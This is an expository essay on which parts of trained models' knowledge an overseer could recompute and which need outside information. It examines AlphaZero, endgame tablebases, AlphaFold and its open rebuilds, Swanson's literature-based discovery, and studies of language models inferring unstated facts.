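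*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the final version of the work by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of a nine-hour training run. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6. But it still needed to search during play. Ruoss and colleagues tested a later version, which had a tournament rating of 1992 when it chose moves by the network's value estimates alone and 2470 when it ran 400 simulations per move. With that gap, the searching version should score about 94% against the other.

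### What enters besides the rules

Silver and colleagues list the chess knowledge that they built in. They matched the network's layout to the grid of the board, and they used the rules to encode positions and moves. The typical number of legal moves determined how much random noise they added to the search, and the typical length of a game determined when they declared a very long one drawn. An overseer could estimate both figures by having a program play games. The rest of what shapes the weights has little to do with chess:

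| Input | What it affects | What an overseer without it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, such as the number of layers | How much the network can learn, and how fast | Try several designs and keep the one that plays best |
| Settings, such as the number of simulations | Whether training succeeds, and how fast | Try several values in the same way |
| Random seeds | The starting weights, the noise and the choice of moves in self-play | Draw new ones |
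| Hardware timing | Which games are ready at each training step | Accept whatever timing her own machines produce |

AlphaZero's architecture and settings contain a small amount of information, which Silver and colleagues published. Some of it came from earlier computation. DeepMind had automatically tuned the search settings on Go for the predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, and reused them for all of AlphaZero's games. The results do not seem to depend on getting every choice exactly right. For example, a different encoding of chess moves led to almost the same final strength, with slightly slower training.

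Even if DeepMind had kept the training recipe secret, an overseer with enough computing power could have found one that worked. Using the rules of the game, she could compare any two candidate recipes by having the programs they produced play each other. So a missing recipe causes only a computation gap in chess, unlike in domains where judging a candidate requires data she doesn't have.

Seeds and timing are harder to classify. AlphaZero used 5,000 processors to generate games while others trained the network, and each new game used the latest weights. The games available at a given training step therefore depended on which processors finished first, so a second run with the same seeds would soon diverge from the first. If AlphaZero had run on one processor, a short seed would have fixed every random choice.

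To reproduce the weights exactly, an overseer would need a log of that timing. Recording the order in which 44 million games arrived could take up to about 130 megabytes (MB). The version that Ruoss and colleagues tested has 27.6 million weights, or about 110 MB at four bytes each. The log could therefore be larger than the weight file, which would make the previous section's upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity useless. Strictly speaking, much of the information in the weight file might not follow from the rules.

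Hardly any of the difference between two training runs would be information about chess. Silver and colleagues found that all their independent training runs reached similar strength. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* repeated its analysis on a second run with a different seed, and the probes found the same concepts. Two equally strong networks may still choose different moves in the same position, since chess positions often have several good moves. A rerun can therefore help an overseer judge whether a move is good, but it may not explain why the original network chose it.

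### Endgame tablebases

AlphaZero only estimates who is winning. An endgame tablebase stores the exact answer for positions with few pieces, which makes it the limiting case of amortized computation. A program generates the table by working backwards from checkmate. It first marks every position where the side to move is checkmated as a loss. Next it marks as wins the positions from which a player can reach one of those in one move. Then it marks as losses the positions in which every legal move gives the opponent a win, and it repeats the last two steps until it finds no more. All the remaining positions are draws. The procedure involves no learning, and random choices cannot affect the result.

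| Pieces, including kings | Positions | Size of the tablebase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | 1 GB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB |
| 8, partial | About 500 trillion | About 69 TB |
| 8, complete | 38,000 trillion | 1,500 to 2,000 TB (estimate) |

Lichess' *Op1* explains why the partial eight-piece table, which recently went online, covers only positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until there has been a capture, so the program could solve these positions without solving most of the others. The table's positions make up only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that people reach in games.

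The estimate for the complete set was posted by syzygy, who wrote a new generating program, in the forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* in May 2026. On a single machine with 256 GB of memory, the program took less than six hours to solve the ending of four knights against two rooks, which has about 570 billion positions. Its totals of wins, draws and losses exactly matched those Marc Bourzutschky had obtained independently, a degree of agreement that no two AlphaZero runs would reach.

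Syzygy and Bourzutschky had to agree on which positions to count. A reader pointed out that one of the example positions could never occur in a legal game, because two knights were giving check at once. Syzygy had noticed this too, but kept such positions so that the totals would stay comparable with Bourzutschky's.

Anyone can check an entry against the entries for positions one move later. If the table lists a position as a win in three plies, at least one legal move must lead to a loss in two for the opponent, and no move may lead to a faster loss. If every entry in a table with distances to mate passes this test, the whole table is correct. The rules determine which positions are checkmates, the entries one ply away depend only on those, and the same reasoning applies to each greater distance.

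The distances are necessary because, without them, a table could list a cycle of positions as won because each led to the next, even though none led to mate. Every entry would still be consistent with its neighbours. Checking one entry against its neighbours proves less than checking every entry, because the neighbours could be wrong too.

Recomputing one entry in a chess endgame tablebase from scratch can be much harder than recomputing a logarithm. Lichess gives the example of a rook and three pawns against a rook and one pawn. Because the pawns can promote to various pieces, solving that ending correctly means solving 175 eight-piece endings.

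The rules also determine the true value of every position with 32 pieces, but no one can store a table of that size. AlphaZero's network can be seen as a small, approximate substitute for such a table. Its estimates may be wrong, but the overseer already has the rules, which fully determine the right answers.

### A network that learned from a search engine

The experiment by Ruoss and colleagues is the clearest one on amortization because it separates search from learning. Stockfish did all the searching, and the network only learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations. The largest network, with 270 million weights, chooses a move in about 57 milliseconds, while Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds at the setting that produced the data.

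The network's rating of 2895 against people on Lichess overstates its strength. Against other programs it was rated 2299, while Stockfish, at the setting used to produce the data, was rated 2713. That difference gives Stockfish an expected score of about 92% against the network. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons why the network did better against people. Its occasional tactical mistakes may hurt its results more against programs, and people tend to resign lost positions that a program would play out. People and programs also rarely play each other, so ratings from the two groups may not be comparable.

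Larger networks stored more of Stockfish's judgement. A network with 9 million weights solved 88.9% of the test puzzles, while one with 270 million solved 95.4%. Among small networks trained on the same number of examples, those that learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations were rated about 250 points higher than one that learned to predict only its preferred move.

Part of the gap to Stockfish comes from missing information rather than insufficient computation. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network's input is only the current board, which doesn't show which positions came earlier. Extra training can't supply that history. Ruoss and colleagues partly worked around the problem with a separate check for moves that would complete a repetition.

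The network also had trouble finishing won games. Several winning moves could all fall into its highest category, and it sometimes switched between plans without giving checkmate. When its five best moves all looked almost certain to win, the program therefore used Stockfish to confirm this and then played Stockfish's choice, so the network "without search" had some help from search in won positions.

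The experiment's training data also derives less directly from the rules of chess than AlphaZero's does. The positions came from games people played, and human ideas about chess influenced the evaluations. According to Ruoss and colleagues, the neural network that Stockfish 16 uses to evaluate positions learned from an earlier version of Stockfish. That version used a formula based on human heuristics, with terms for features such as pawn structure and king safety, and its developers set the weights partly by hand.

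An overseer without these heuristics may still have all the information needed to work out good play. The rules of chess determine whether an exposed king is dangerous, and AlphaZero learned to play well without being told that it is. But an overseer who wanted to reproduce Stockfish's particular judgements, including its mistakes, would need the heuristics themselves.

A book of human openings records which first moves people have played, which depends on history as well as on the rules. AlphaZero rediscovered all twelve of the most popular human chess openings during self-play, but in shogi it often played one of the two most common human openings and rarely the other. Self-play can show which openings are sound, but not which ones people have favoured.

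### Language models that set their own problems

Several groups have tried to train language models in a similar way. In Absolute Zero (Zhao et al., 2025), a single model writes short programming problems and then solves them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. A code runner checks the answers, so this stage of training needs no problems or solutions written by people.

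The code runner provides a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as the rules do in chess. A proof checker can do the same for mathematics. But AlphaZero started from random weights, while Absolute Zero started from a model already trained on human text and code. Without that training, the model could hardly have written a sensible problem.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) divides self-play systems into a proposer that sets problems, a solver that answers them and a verifier that judges the answers. When one model fills all three roles, everything it produces is a transformation of what its pretrained weights already contain, which adds no information by Shannon's measure. The model can still improve, because working through the problems may let it use patterns it previously could not distinguish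 from randomness.

These systems often stop improving after a few rounds. Liu and colleagues cite two projects in which performance peaked early and then declined, and they note that Absolute Zero's proposer tended to write trivial problems, such as a program that returns its input unchanged. AlphaZero largely avoids this because its opponent is the same network and improves along with it. A language model has no such opponent, so the training method has to keep the problems at the right level of difficulty.

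Liu and colleagues use epiplexity to define the useful level of difficulty. A problem that is too easy contains little structure for the model to learn, and one that is too hard looks like noise to it. Useful problems fall between these extremes, in a range that shifts as the model improves. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend updating the proposer and verifier whenever the solver gets better, and giving the model more weights or longer reasoning as training continues.

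They also rely on the fact that setting or checking a problem often takes less work than solving it. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. They quote a theorem of Finzi and colleagues about one-way functions. It shows that, for an observer with limited computation, the uncertainty about the input given the output exceeds the uncertainty about the output given the input by at least c × log n bits, where n is the length of the input and c is a constant. This guarantee is again small, and the theorem doesn't show that self-play can turn the asymmetry into lasting improvement.

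The third recommendation is to bring in new material from outside, because a closed system has only finite information to work with. Even a small amount of information can have many consequences, and a closed system can keep learning as long as it finds new ones and can check them reliably. AlphaZero had only a page of rules and kept improving for hours. The argument for outside material is stronger in subjects such as medicine, where no program can settle whether an answer is right.

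Whether self-play by a language model counts as pure computation therefore depends on what the overseer has. If she can download the starting weights and the training program, and a code runner checks the answers, she could repeat the self-play stage and faces only a computation gap. If the starting weights are secret, any information gap they create carries over to the final model. Some systems also periodically add correct answers from outside to keep the verifier accurate, and she would need those too.

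In mathematics, the two kinds of gap can occur together. An overseer with unlimited computing power could derive any theorem that passes a proof checker. But the axioms have endless consequences, most of which interest no one, and she could not learn from the axioms which ones people care about. A model trained on human mathematics contains some information about that.

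## AlphaFold and the experiments behind its data

AlphaZero could produce its own training data because the rules of chess decide the result of every game. DeepMind had no comparable way to determine the shapes of proteins, so it trained AlphaFold on shapes that laboratories had measured. Because proteins follow the laws of physics, it is unclear whether the measurements are information that an overseer could never have calculated or only save her an extremely long calculation.

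### From sequence to structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. Most chains fold into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe AlphaFold 2, which takes the string and returns a position for every atom except the hydrogens. In 2020 they entered it in a blind contest to predict unpublished structures. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

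Besides the sequence, the network receives an alignment, a table of related sequences with matching positions in the same column. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* explains that the alignment helps because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together. If one becomes bulkier, the protein may stop working unless its neighbour becomes smaller, so over millions of years the two columns change in step. The network can also receive the structures of a few related proteins, if laboratories have solved any.

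AlphaFold 2 works in two stages. The first keeps a grid with an entry for every pair of amino acids and refines it through 48 blocks of layers. Each block updates the entry for a pair using the entries that link each of the two amino acids to a third, since the three distances must form a possible triangle. The second stage starts with all the amino acids at a single point and moves and rotates them into a structure. The program then feeds the result back through the whole network a few times. Training mainly minimizes the distance between the predicted and measured positions of the atoms.

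### Observation and stored work in the training data

The measured structures come from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive. By 2021 laboratories had solved the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, and each had taken months to years. At six months each, that would be 50,000 years of work. Even so, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiments covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. The archive consists mostly of observations, although laboratories also need some computation to turn X-ray patterns into atomic positions.

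Alignments combine observation with stored computation. Researchers collected soil, seawater or tissue and read the DNA in it, and one database that DeepMind compiled and released covers 2.2 billion sequences. The sequences record which mutations survived, and survival depends on the history of life as well as on physics. The computation is finding a protein's relatives in these databases and lining them up.

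DeepMind did not release its alignments or its training code. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt both from public sources in *OpenFold*, so an overseer without them mainly lacked the computation needed to recreate them. Rebuilding them also involved some guesswork. Their filters selected about 270,000 alignments for one part of the training set, while DeepMind selected 355,993 from the same database. They suspect that the published description of one filtering step was ambiguous.

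AlphaFold 2 needs only a moderate number of related sequences to predict a protein's structure well. Its accuracy drops substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences and improves little beyond 100. Jumper and colleagues also tested it without two large collections of environmental DNA sequences. Removing either one lowered accuracy by less than a point on a 100-point scale, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. Much of this data is therefore redundant, as long as some of it remains.

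The third ingredient, AlphaFold's own predictions, consists entirely of stored computation. Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on measured structures and used it to predict the shapes of 355,993 other sequences. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. The predictions contain no information about proteins beyond what was already in the PDB and the sequences used to make them. They still help, partly because the second network has to match them using fragments of the chain and thinned-out alignments, which is harder than the first network's task.

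OpenFold reused some of this stored work. Its developers used AlphaFold 2's weights to produce the predicted structures because training an initial network would have been too expensive, according to *OpenProteinSet*. OpenFold scored 73.8 on 90 test cases, nearly matching AlphaFold 2's 74.6. But it could have inherited AlphaFold 2's mistakes, so an overseer who wanted an independent check on AlphaFold 2 would have to train the initial network herself.

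### Simulation as a substitute for measurement

Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme with chemicals and found that it regained its shape and activity once he removed them. For proteins like this one, the sequence and ordinary physics determine the structure, so an overseer with unlimited computation could recreate the PDB entry without a laboratory. The archive would then be a store of results that follow from known laws, much as AlphaZero's self-play games follow from the rules of chess.

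The direct way to compute how a protein folds is molecular dynamics. A program calculates the forces on every atom of the protein and the surrounding water, moves the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats. Each step covers about two femtoseconds (2×10⁻¹⁵ seconds), because atoms vibrate too fast for longer steps. Simulating a millisecond therefore takes about 500 billion steps, each involving thousands or tens of thousands of atoms.

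In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research simulated the folding of 12 small proteins, of 10 to 80 amino acids, on Anton, a supercomputer they had built for such simulations. The simulations covered between 100 microseconds and a millisecond. Anton simulated very roughly 10 microseconds of motion a day, so a millisecond took months. Many larger proteins take a second or more to fold, and simulating one second would have taken Anton over 250 years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure of a 384-amino-acid protein in about a minute on one graphics processor, not counting the search for related sequences.

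Jumper and colleagues give two other reasons why simulation was so difficult. One is that models of the physics are not accurate enough. Practical simulations use simplified formulas for the forces, with constants that chemists have fitted to experiments or to quantum calculations. In principle an overseer could calculate the forces from quantum mechanics alone, using vastly more computation, so this problem is also mostly due to a lack of computation.

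For a protein that folds by itself, the observations in the PDB close a computation gap. Someone who can't simulate the folding can make the protein, let it fold in a test tube, and measure the result. The remedies for the two kinds of gap overlap here because a laboratory can replace a calculation that would take centuries, whereas in chess there is nothing to measure.

The other reason is that a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, so physics and the sequence may not be enough. Some proteins fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing molecule that carries oxygen in blood. Others link parts of a larger complex and get their shape almost entirely from contact with other chains. Simulating such a protein alone in water would give the wrong answer, however accurate the physics. The overseer would also need to know what else is present in the cell.

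AlphaFold 2 can often predict the right shape for a haem protein even though its input does not include the haem. It is trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the PDB, and laboratories usually solved such proteins with the haem in place. Training on the PDB therefore gives the model information about proteins' typical surroundings, including the conditions that experimenters happened to choose. An overseer could not derive those choices from the amino-acid sequence.

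The same tendency can cause wrong predictions. Cereblon, a human protein that several cancer drugs bind to, is open on its own and closes when a drug binds. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the successor model predicts the closed shape with or without a drug, even though its input specifies whether one is present.

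Fold-switching proteins are a harder test because they rearrange part of their structure in response to signals in the cell. AlphaFold 2 has predicted both shapes of some of them, but *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* found that every structure it examined was in OpenFold's training set, which closely reproduces AlphaFold's. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes a cleaner experiment, in which Bryant and Noé retrained the AlphaFold 2 network after removing proteins' alternative shapes from the data. The retrained network correctly predicted 57% of the missing shapes, mostly where the change was small or moderate. It consistently failed on fold switchers whose second shape it had not seen, so it seems to need experimental measurements of those shapes.

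In 2022, *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* tested whether AlphaFold and similar models have learned a fast simulation of folding. It treated the intermediate structures inside several predictors as if they were steps in folding. AlphaFold 2's intermediate structures predicted how proteins fold, for instance whether they pass through a stable halfway stage, with only 61% accuracy. That counts against a compressed simulation of the folding process, but it doesn't rule out knowledge of which final shapes are physically stable. Ahdritz and colleagues refer to evidence that the fully trained network acquires something like an energy function, which scores how plausible a structure is.

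### How much of the archive the model needs

Ahdritz and colleagues retrained OpenFold on random subsets of its roughly 132,000 distinct measured chains. They excluded predicted structures to keep out information from the full archive. They scored the network's predictions from 0 to 1 by how well predicted distances between nearby amino acids matched the measured ones. With 10,000 chains, or 7.6% of the total, the network passed 0.81 after 7,000 training steps. With all the chains, it peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 steps.

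Training on only 1,000 chains, less than 1% of the total, still gave a score of 0.64. The first AlphaFold, which learned from more than 100,000 chains, had a median of 0.62 when it won the equivalent contest in 2018, though the proteins were different, so the comparison is loose. A better network made up for having 99,000 fewer chains, which would take nearly 50,000 years of laboratory work to produce at six months per structure.

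These runs were short, and OpenFold reaches about 0.90 after full training. The short runs also missed rarer protein features, such as uncommon kinds of helix. So the experiments don't show that 10,000 structures would be enough to reproduce the finished model.

A random sample still includes most kinds of protein. In a second set of experiments, the researchers removed whole families of shapes, using a standard classification that divides proteins into 42 broad architectures and 1,385 more specific topologies. They set some categories aside for testing, trained on all or part of the rest, and then scored each network on a common set of recent proteins:

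| Share of the remaining categories used in training | Score when selecting topologies | Score when selecting architectures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.795 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.678 | 0.627 |
| 5% | 0.567 | 0.586 |

Variety in the training data matters more than quantity. A network trained on about 6,400 chains from 10% of the topologies did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random. But none of the networks failed completely. One trained almost entirely on proteins made of helices still scored above 0.7 on proteins that combine helices with flat sheets, although it predicted the sheets imprecisely. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the network learns mainly from local patterns, which recur in proteins with quite different overall shapes.

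The alignments weaken the case for calling the archive dispensable. All of these networks still had them, and they contain a great deal of information about structure. Earlier methods could use correlated mutations in alignments to infer which amino acids touch, without any measured structures. OpenFold's results therefore show that few structures are needed when sequences are plentiful, because the sequences supply some of the same information.

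### Company-owned structures and the newer models

AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Abramson and colleagues trained it on PDB structures released by the end of September 2021, along with predictions from an earlier AlphaFold. The new network tended to predict compact structure in parts of a protein that have none. Training on the earlier model's predictions, which showed those parts as long loose loops, corrected this. DeepMind published the code for running the model in November 2024 (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Addendum*). The weights are available only for certain non-commercial uses, at DeepMind's discretion, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

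Open projects have since rebuilt much of this. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium released training datasets and tools for OpenFold3, which it describes as competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most kinds of molecule. In May Biohub (2026), a research organization, released ESMFold2 and a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Such a model can store in its weights some of the evolutionary patterns that AlphaFold 2 extracts from an alignment, which replaces a repeated search with amortized computation.

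Much of the training data for OpenDDE, an open model from July 2026, is the output of earlier computation. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) reports that in one training stage, 38% of the examples were measured structures and 62% were predicted ones. The measured structures all date from before a September 2021 cutoff, so the newer predictions add computation but no later measurements.

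Drug companies have measurements that are not in the PDB. The archive holds more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Apheris, a Berlin company, organized a project in which AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda trained OpenFold3 further on 20,167 private structures. Each firm trained the model inside its own systems, so no structure left its owner. The project combined the five firms' weight changes after every ten training steps, according to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*.

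Apheris' *alphafold is running out of data* reports a test on 1,056 further private structures. The share with a good prediction of the contact between protein and molecule rose from 35.6% to 52.1%, and the share with the molecule in the right position rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. Apheris sells the software behind the project. The test structures came from the same five firms, which probably favours the new model. But the new model also beat every model given extra training on a single firm's structures, which suggests that the additional measurements mattered and not just the additional training.

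Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, has disclosed less about its system, IsoDDE. On February 10, 2026, the company announced that IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test with proteins and small molecules. The system uses public, synthetic and licensed data, according to Scientific American, which also quotes researcher Gabriele Corso doubting that the proprietary data were essential. OpenDDE gives Corso's view some support. It used no company-owned structures and came close to IsoDDE at predicting how antibodies bind their targets, although its developers' own comparison still shows a gap. That result is little evidence about small-molecule drugs, where the five firms' structures helped so much.

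| Model | Measured structures | What outsiders can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | PDB | Weights and prediction code, but not the original training code or alignments |
| OpenFold | PDB | Weights, training code and data |
| AlphaFold 3 | PDB | Prediction code, and weights for some non-commercial uses |
| OpenFold3 | PDB | Model, training data and tools |
| OpenDDE | PDB and a public antibody database | Weights, training code and the data mixture |
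| OpenFold3 with the five firms' data | PDB and 20,167 private structures | The original OpenFold3 only |
| IsoDDE | Public and licensed data | Published test results |

The firms that jointly trained OpenFold3 own the resulting weights. None of them could reproduce the model alone, because each has only its own share of the structures. A firm could measure the structure of a particular protein-drug complex, or in principle simulate it, but neither would reveal which of the other firms' structures had shaped the model's prediction.

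## Language models and conclusions left undrawn in public text

Large language models are trained on text about almost every subject, so they learn many facts that no calculation could supply. They can also learn some conclusions that the text implies but nobody has written down. An overseer with the same texts lacks different things depending on whether she is asking about a fact or an unstated conclusion.

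| Content | Example | What an overseer with the same texts lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent facts | A well-known person's date of birth | Nothing, once she looks it up |
| Obscure facts | The title of a puzzle in a student hacking contest | A search through all the text |
| Undrawn conclusions | Fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease | The work of finding which texts to combine |
| Statistical regularities | English speakers write "the adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", not "herself" | The computation needed to extract a pattern from many sentences |

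### Facts to look up

A fact is contingent if it could have been otherwise and nothing else the overseer knows settles it. Somebody born in the twentieth century could have been born on any of about 36,500 days, so the date contains up to about 15 bits of information. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) does a similar calculation for founding years. General knowledge might place the founding of a university between 1500 and 2025, but picking out the right year still takes about 9 bits. The overseer can simply read the year if her texts give it, but otherwise she faces an information gap that more computing power won't fill.

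Most obscure facts are contingent too, but finding them takes more work. Li has spent three years asking new models about Hackergame, a hacking contest run by a student computing group in China. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly stated that the contest existed but gave made-up names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenge titles from the 2023 contest, all of which appear in the organizers' online repository.

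An overseer who had the training text could find those titles with an ordinary search. Ten trillion tokens of English take up about 40 terabytes, which a program scanning a gigabyte per second could search in 11 hours. With a prebuilt index, the search would return the titles almost immediately. A person reading 300 words a minute without a break would need more than 47,000 years to read the same text.

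The overseer may have better access to obscure facts than the model, because an index keeps every document and a model doesn't. Li also asked models to name a computer scientist's field and one real piece of their work. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not do this reliably for researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that could be inferred from published articles but not found through any index. Suppose one group of articles shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C. Anyone who reads both can infer that A might affect C. But if neither group cites the other, and no other article cites them together, quite possibly nobody has made the connection.

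The first example concerned Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers close up in the cold. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. One link was blood viscosity, which a fatty acid in fish oil can reduce and which researchers had found to be abnormally high in Raynaud's patients. No citations connected the two groups of articles. Swanson was the first to publish the conclusion that fish oil might help these patients.

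Doctors at Albany Medical College then tested fish oil on 32 patients, giving some of them olive oil as a placebo. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that after six weeks on fish oil, the median time before an attack rose from 31 minutes to 46.5. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs without another disease, the doctors could no longer trigger an attack in 5 of 11 on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Fish oil did not help patients with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease. *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge* (Swanson, 1989), a letter to a journal, cites the trial as support for the method.

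An overseer in 1986 would have faced a computation gap in reaching the hypothesis, since public articles contained enough for her to work it out. She would also have faced an information gap, because only data from patients could show whether fish oil works, and for whom. A language model trained on the same articles could have proposed the trial but not determined its result.

Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe six more examples. In one, eleven indirect connections suggested that a lack of magnesium plays a part in migraine. More than twelve research groups later reported either that migraine patients were short of magnesium or that they improved when they took it.

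The computation gap comes from the number of possible combinations. MEDLINE, a database of medical articles, held 8 million records at the time, which makes 32 trillion pairs. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote software to narrow the search. The software dropped about 5,000 uninformative words and listed the remaining words that two sets of article titles had in common. An expert then decided which of these pointed to a real argument.

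Swanson and Smalheiser did not regard a chain in which A affects B and B affects C as proof that A affects C. A may still have no noticeable effect on C, and a substance can have several effects that work against each other. For example, some evidence from patients already suggested that the drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect connection suggesting that it could also worsen patients' cognitive problems.

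### Predicting materials from old abstracts

Software can now look for connections across the literature of a whole field. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) trained a small neural network called Word2vec on 3.3 million abstracts. It learns 200 numbers for each word by predicting the words that appear nearby, so words used in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. Because chemical formulas count as words, the researchers could rank materials by how closely their numbers matched those for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. They treated a high-ranking material as a prediction if no abstract had mentioned it alongside that word or a related term.

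The compound CsAgGa₂Se₄ was one such prediction. The model's numbers for it linked it to words such as "chalcogenide" and "band gap". Many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides, and nearly all need a band gap. The prediction follows Swanson's chain from A to C, but the links come from word statistics instead of findings that somebody has read.

To test the method, Tshitoyan and colleagues repeated the training for each year from 2001 to 2018, using only abstracts published before that year. A material among the top 50 predictions was on average eight times as likely as a random material to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years. The top five predictions from abstracts published before 2009 included CuGaTe₂, one of the best thermoelectrics known, which researchers first reported in 2012. Researchers reported two others as promising thermoelectrics eight or nine years after the prediction.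 Nobody had yet studied the remaining two, which contain toxic or expensive elements.

The eightfold figure measures which materials researchers chose to study, not how well those materials performed, so word2vec may partly have learned what materials scientists tend to try next. But Tshitoyan and colleagues also compared the predictions with physics simulations of the power factor, one component of thermoelectric performance. The top ten predictions with simulation data had an average power factor 3.6 times that of all the unstudied candidates, so the text contained evidence about the materials themselves.

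For an overseer who had the abstracts, the only gap here was in computation, and it was small because ordinary computers can train a network of this size.

### What models infer across training documents

Word2vec produced only a ranking, which the researchers had to interpret. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could infer a hidden fact from its training documents and then state it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained the finished model a little further) on documents that gave the distances between "City 50337" and known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no document said that City 50337 was Paris.

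The fine-tuning data covered five hidden cities, with about 5,000 examples for each. When the researchers asked which city a label stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It could also often pick out a food that people eat there. When the researchers included up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training on them, the model essentially failed, so it had probably inferred the cities during training.

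A person with a globe could identify Paris from three of the distances. The difficult part would be noticing that the documents giving those distances belonged together. In the experiment they all share the label "City 50337", but evidence in ordinary text has no such label.

Treutlein and colleagues studied this because developers may try to keep a model from learning a dangerous fact by deleting every passage that states it. The model might still infer the fact from hints in the remaining text. An overseer therefore can't show that a model lacks knowledge of a fact by showing that no training document states it.

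The experiment used documents written for the purpose. The ability was unreliable on harder tasks, including one in which each set of examples followed one of two arithmetic rules and nothing indicated that there were two. When asked to identify the pair of rules, the models did better than chance but still poorly. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of that time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

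Later work has found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training data to draw inferences about later training data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which researchers trained a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model to act as Pangolin, it answered in German.

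But models often fail to combine even two facts that they can state separately. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three large open models on questions such as the year in which the director of *Jaws* was born. The test turned off written-out reasoning and used only questions for which the model could give each separate fact correctly. The models correctly answered 37% to 64% of the two-fact questions, and at most 12% of those that combined four or more facts. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and mixed with irrelevant ones, all three models answered every two-fact question correctly.

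The order in which a network processes a question may be part of the explanation. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which models retrieved the linking item, in this case Steven Spielberg, but often did not use it in their later layers. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn to combine facts without writing out the steps, but only from a great deal of data. That may explain why GPT-3.5 could identify Paris from thousands of distances, while much larger models fail on a question about *Jaws*.

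A conclusion that nobody has drawn from the public text may therefore be missing from the model's weights too. A model that reasons before answering can write both facts down first, and Detkov and colleagues' results suggest that it would then usually combine them correctly. But the model would then be drawing the conclusion while answering, so training has amortized only the recall of the separate facts.

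### Regularities spread over many sentences

*The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) distinguishes five forms of undiscovered public knowledge: undrawn conclusions, hidden refutations, solutions to similar problems elsewhere, unnoticed correlations, and the combined evidence of many weak tests. The last two may involve thousands of texts, none of which shows much by itself.

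An experiment by Treutlein and colleagues shows how many texts it can take to detect a simple regularity. Each training document contained individual flips of a named coin. Nobody can tell from one flip whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, and it takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence. The researchers fine-tuned 24 copies of GPT-3.5 on coins with one bias or the other. They could correctly identify which coin a copy was trained on in 22 cases, using the probabilities it assigned to the two possible answers.

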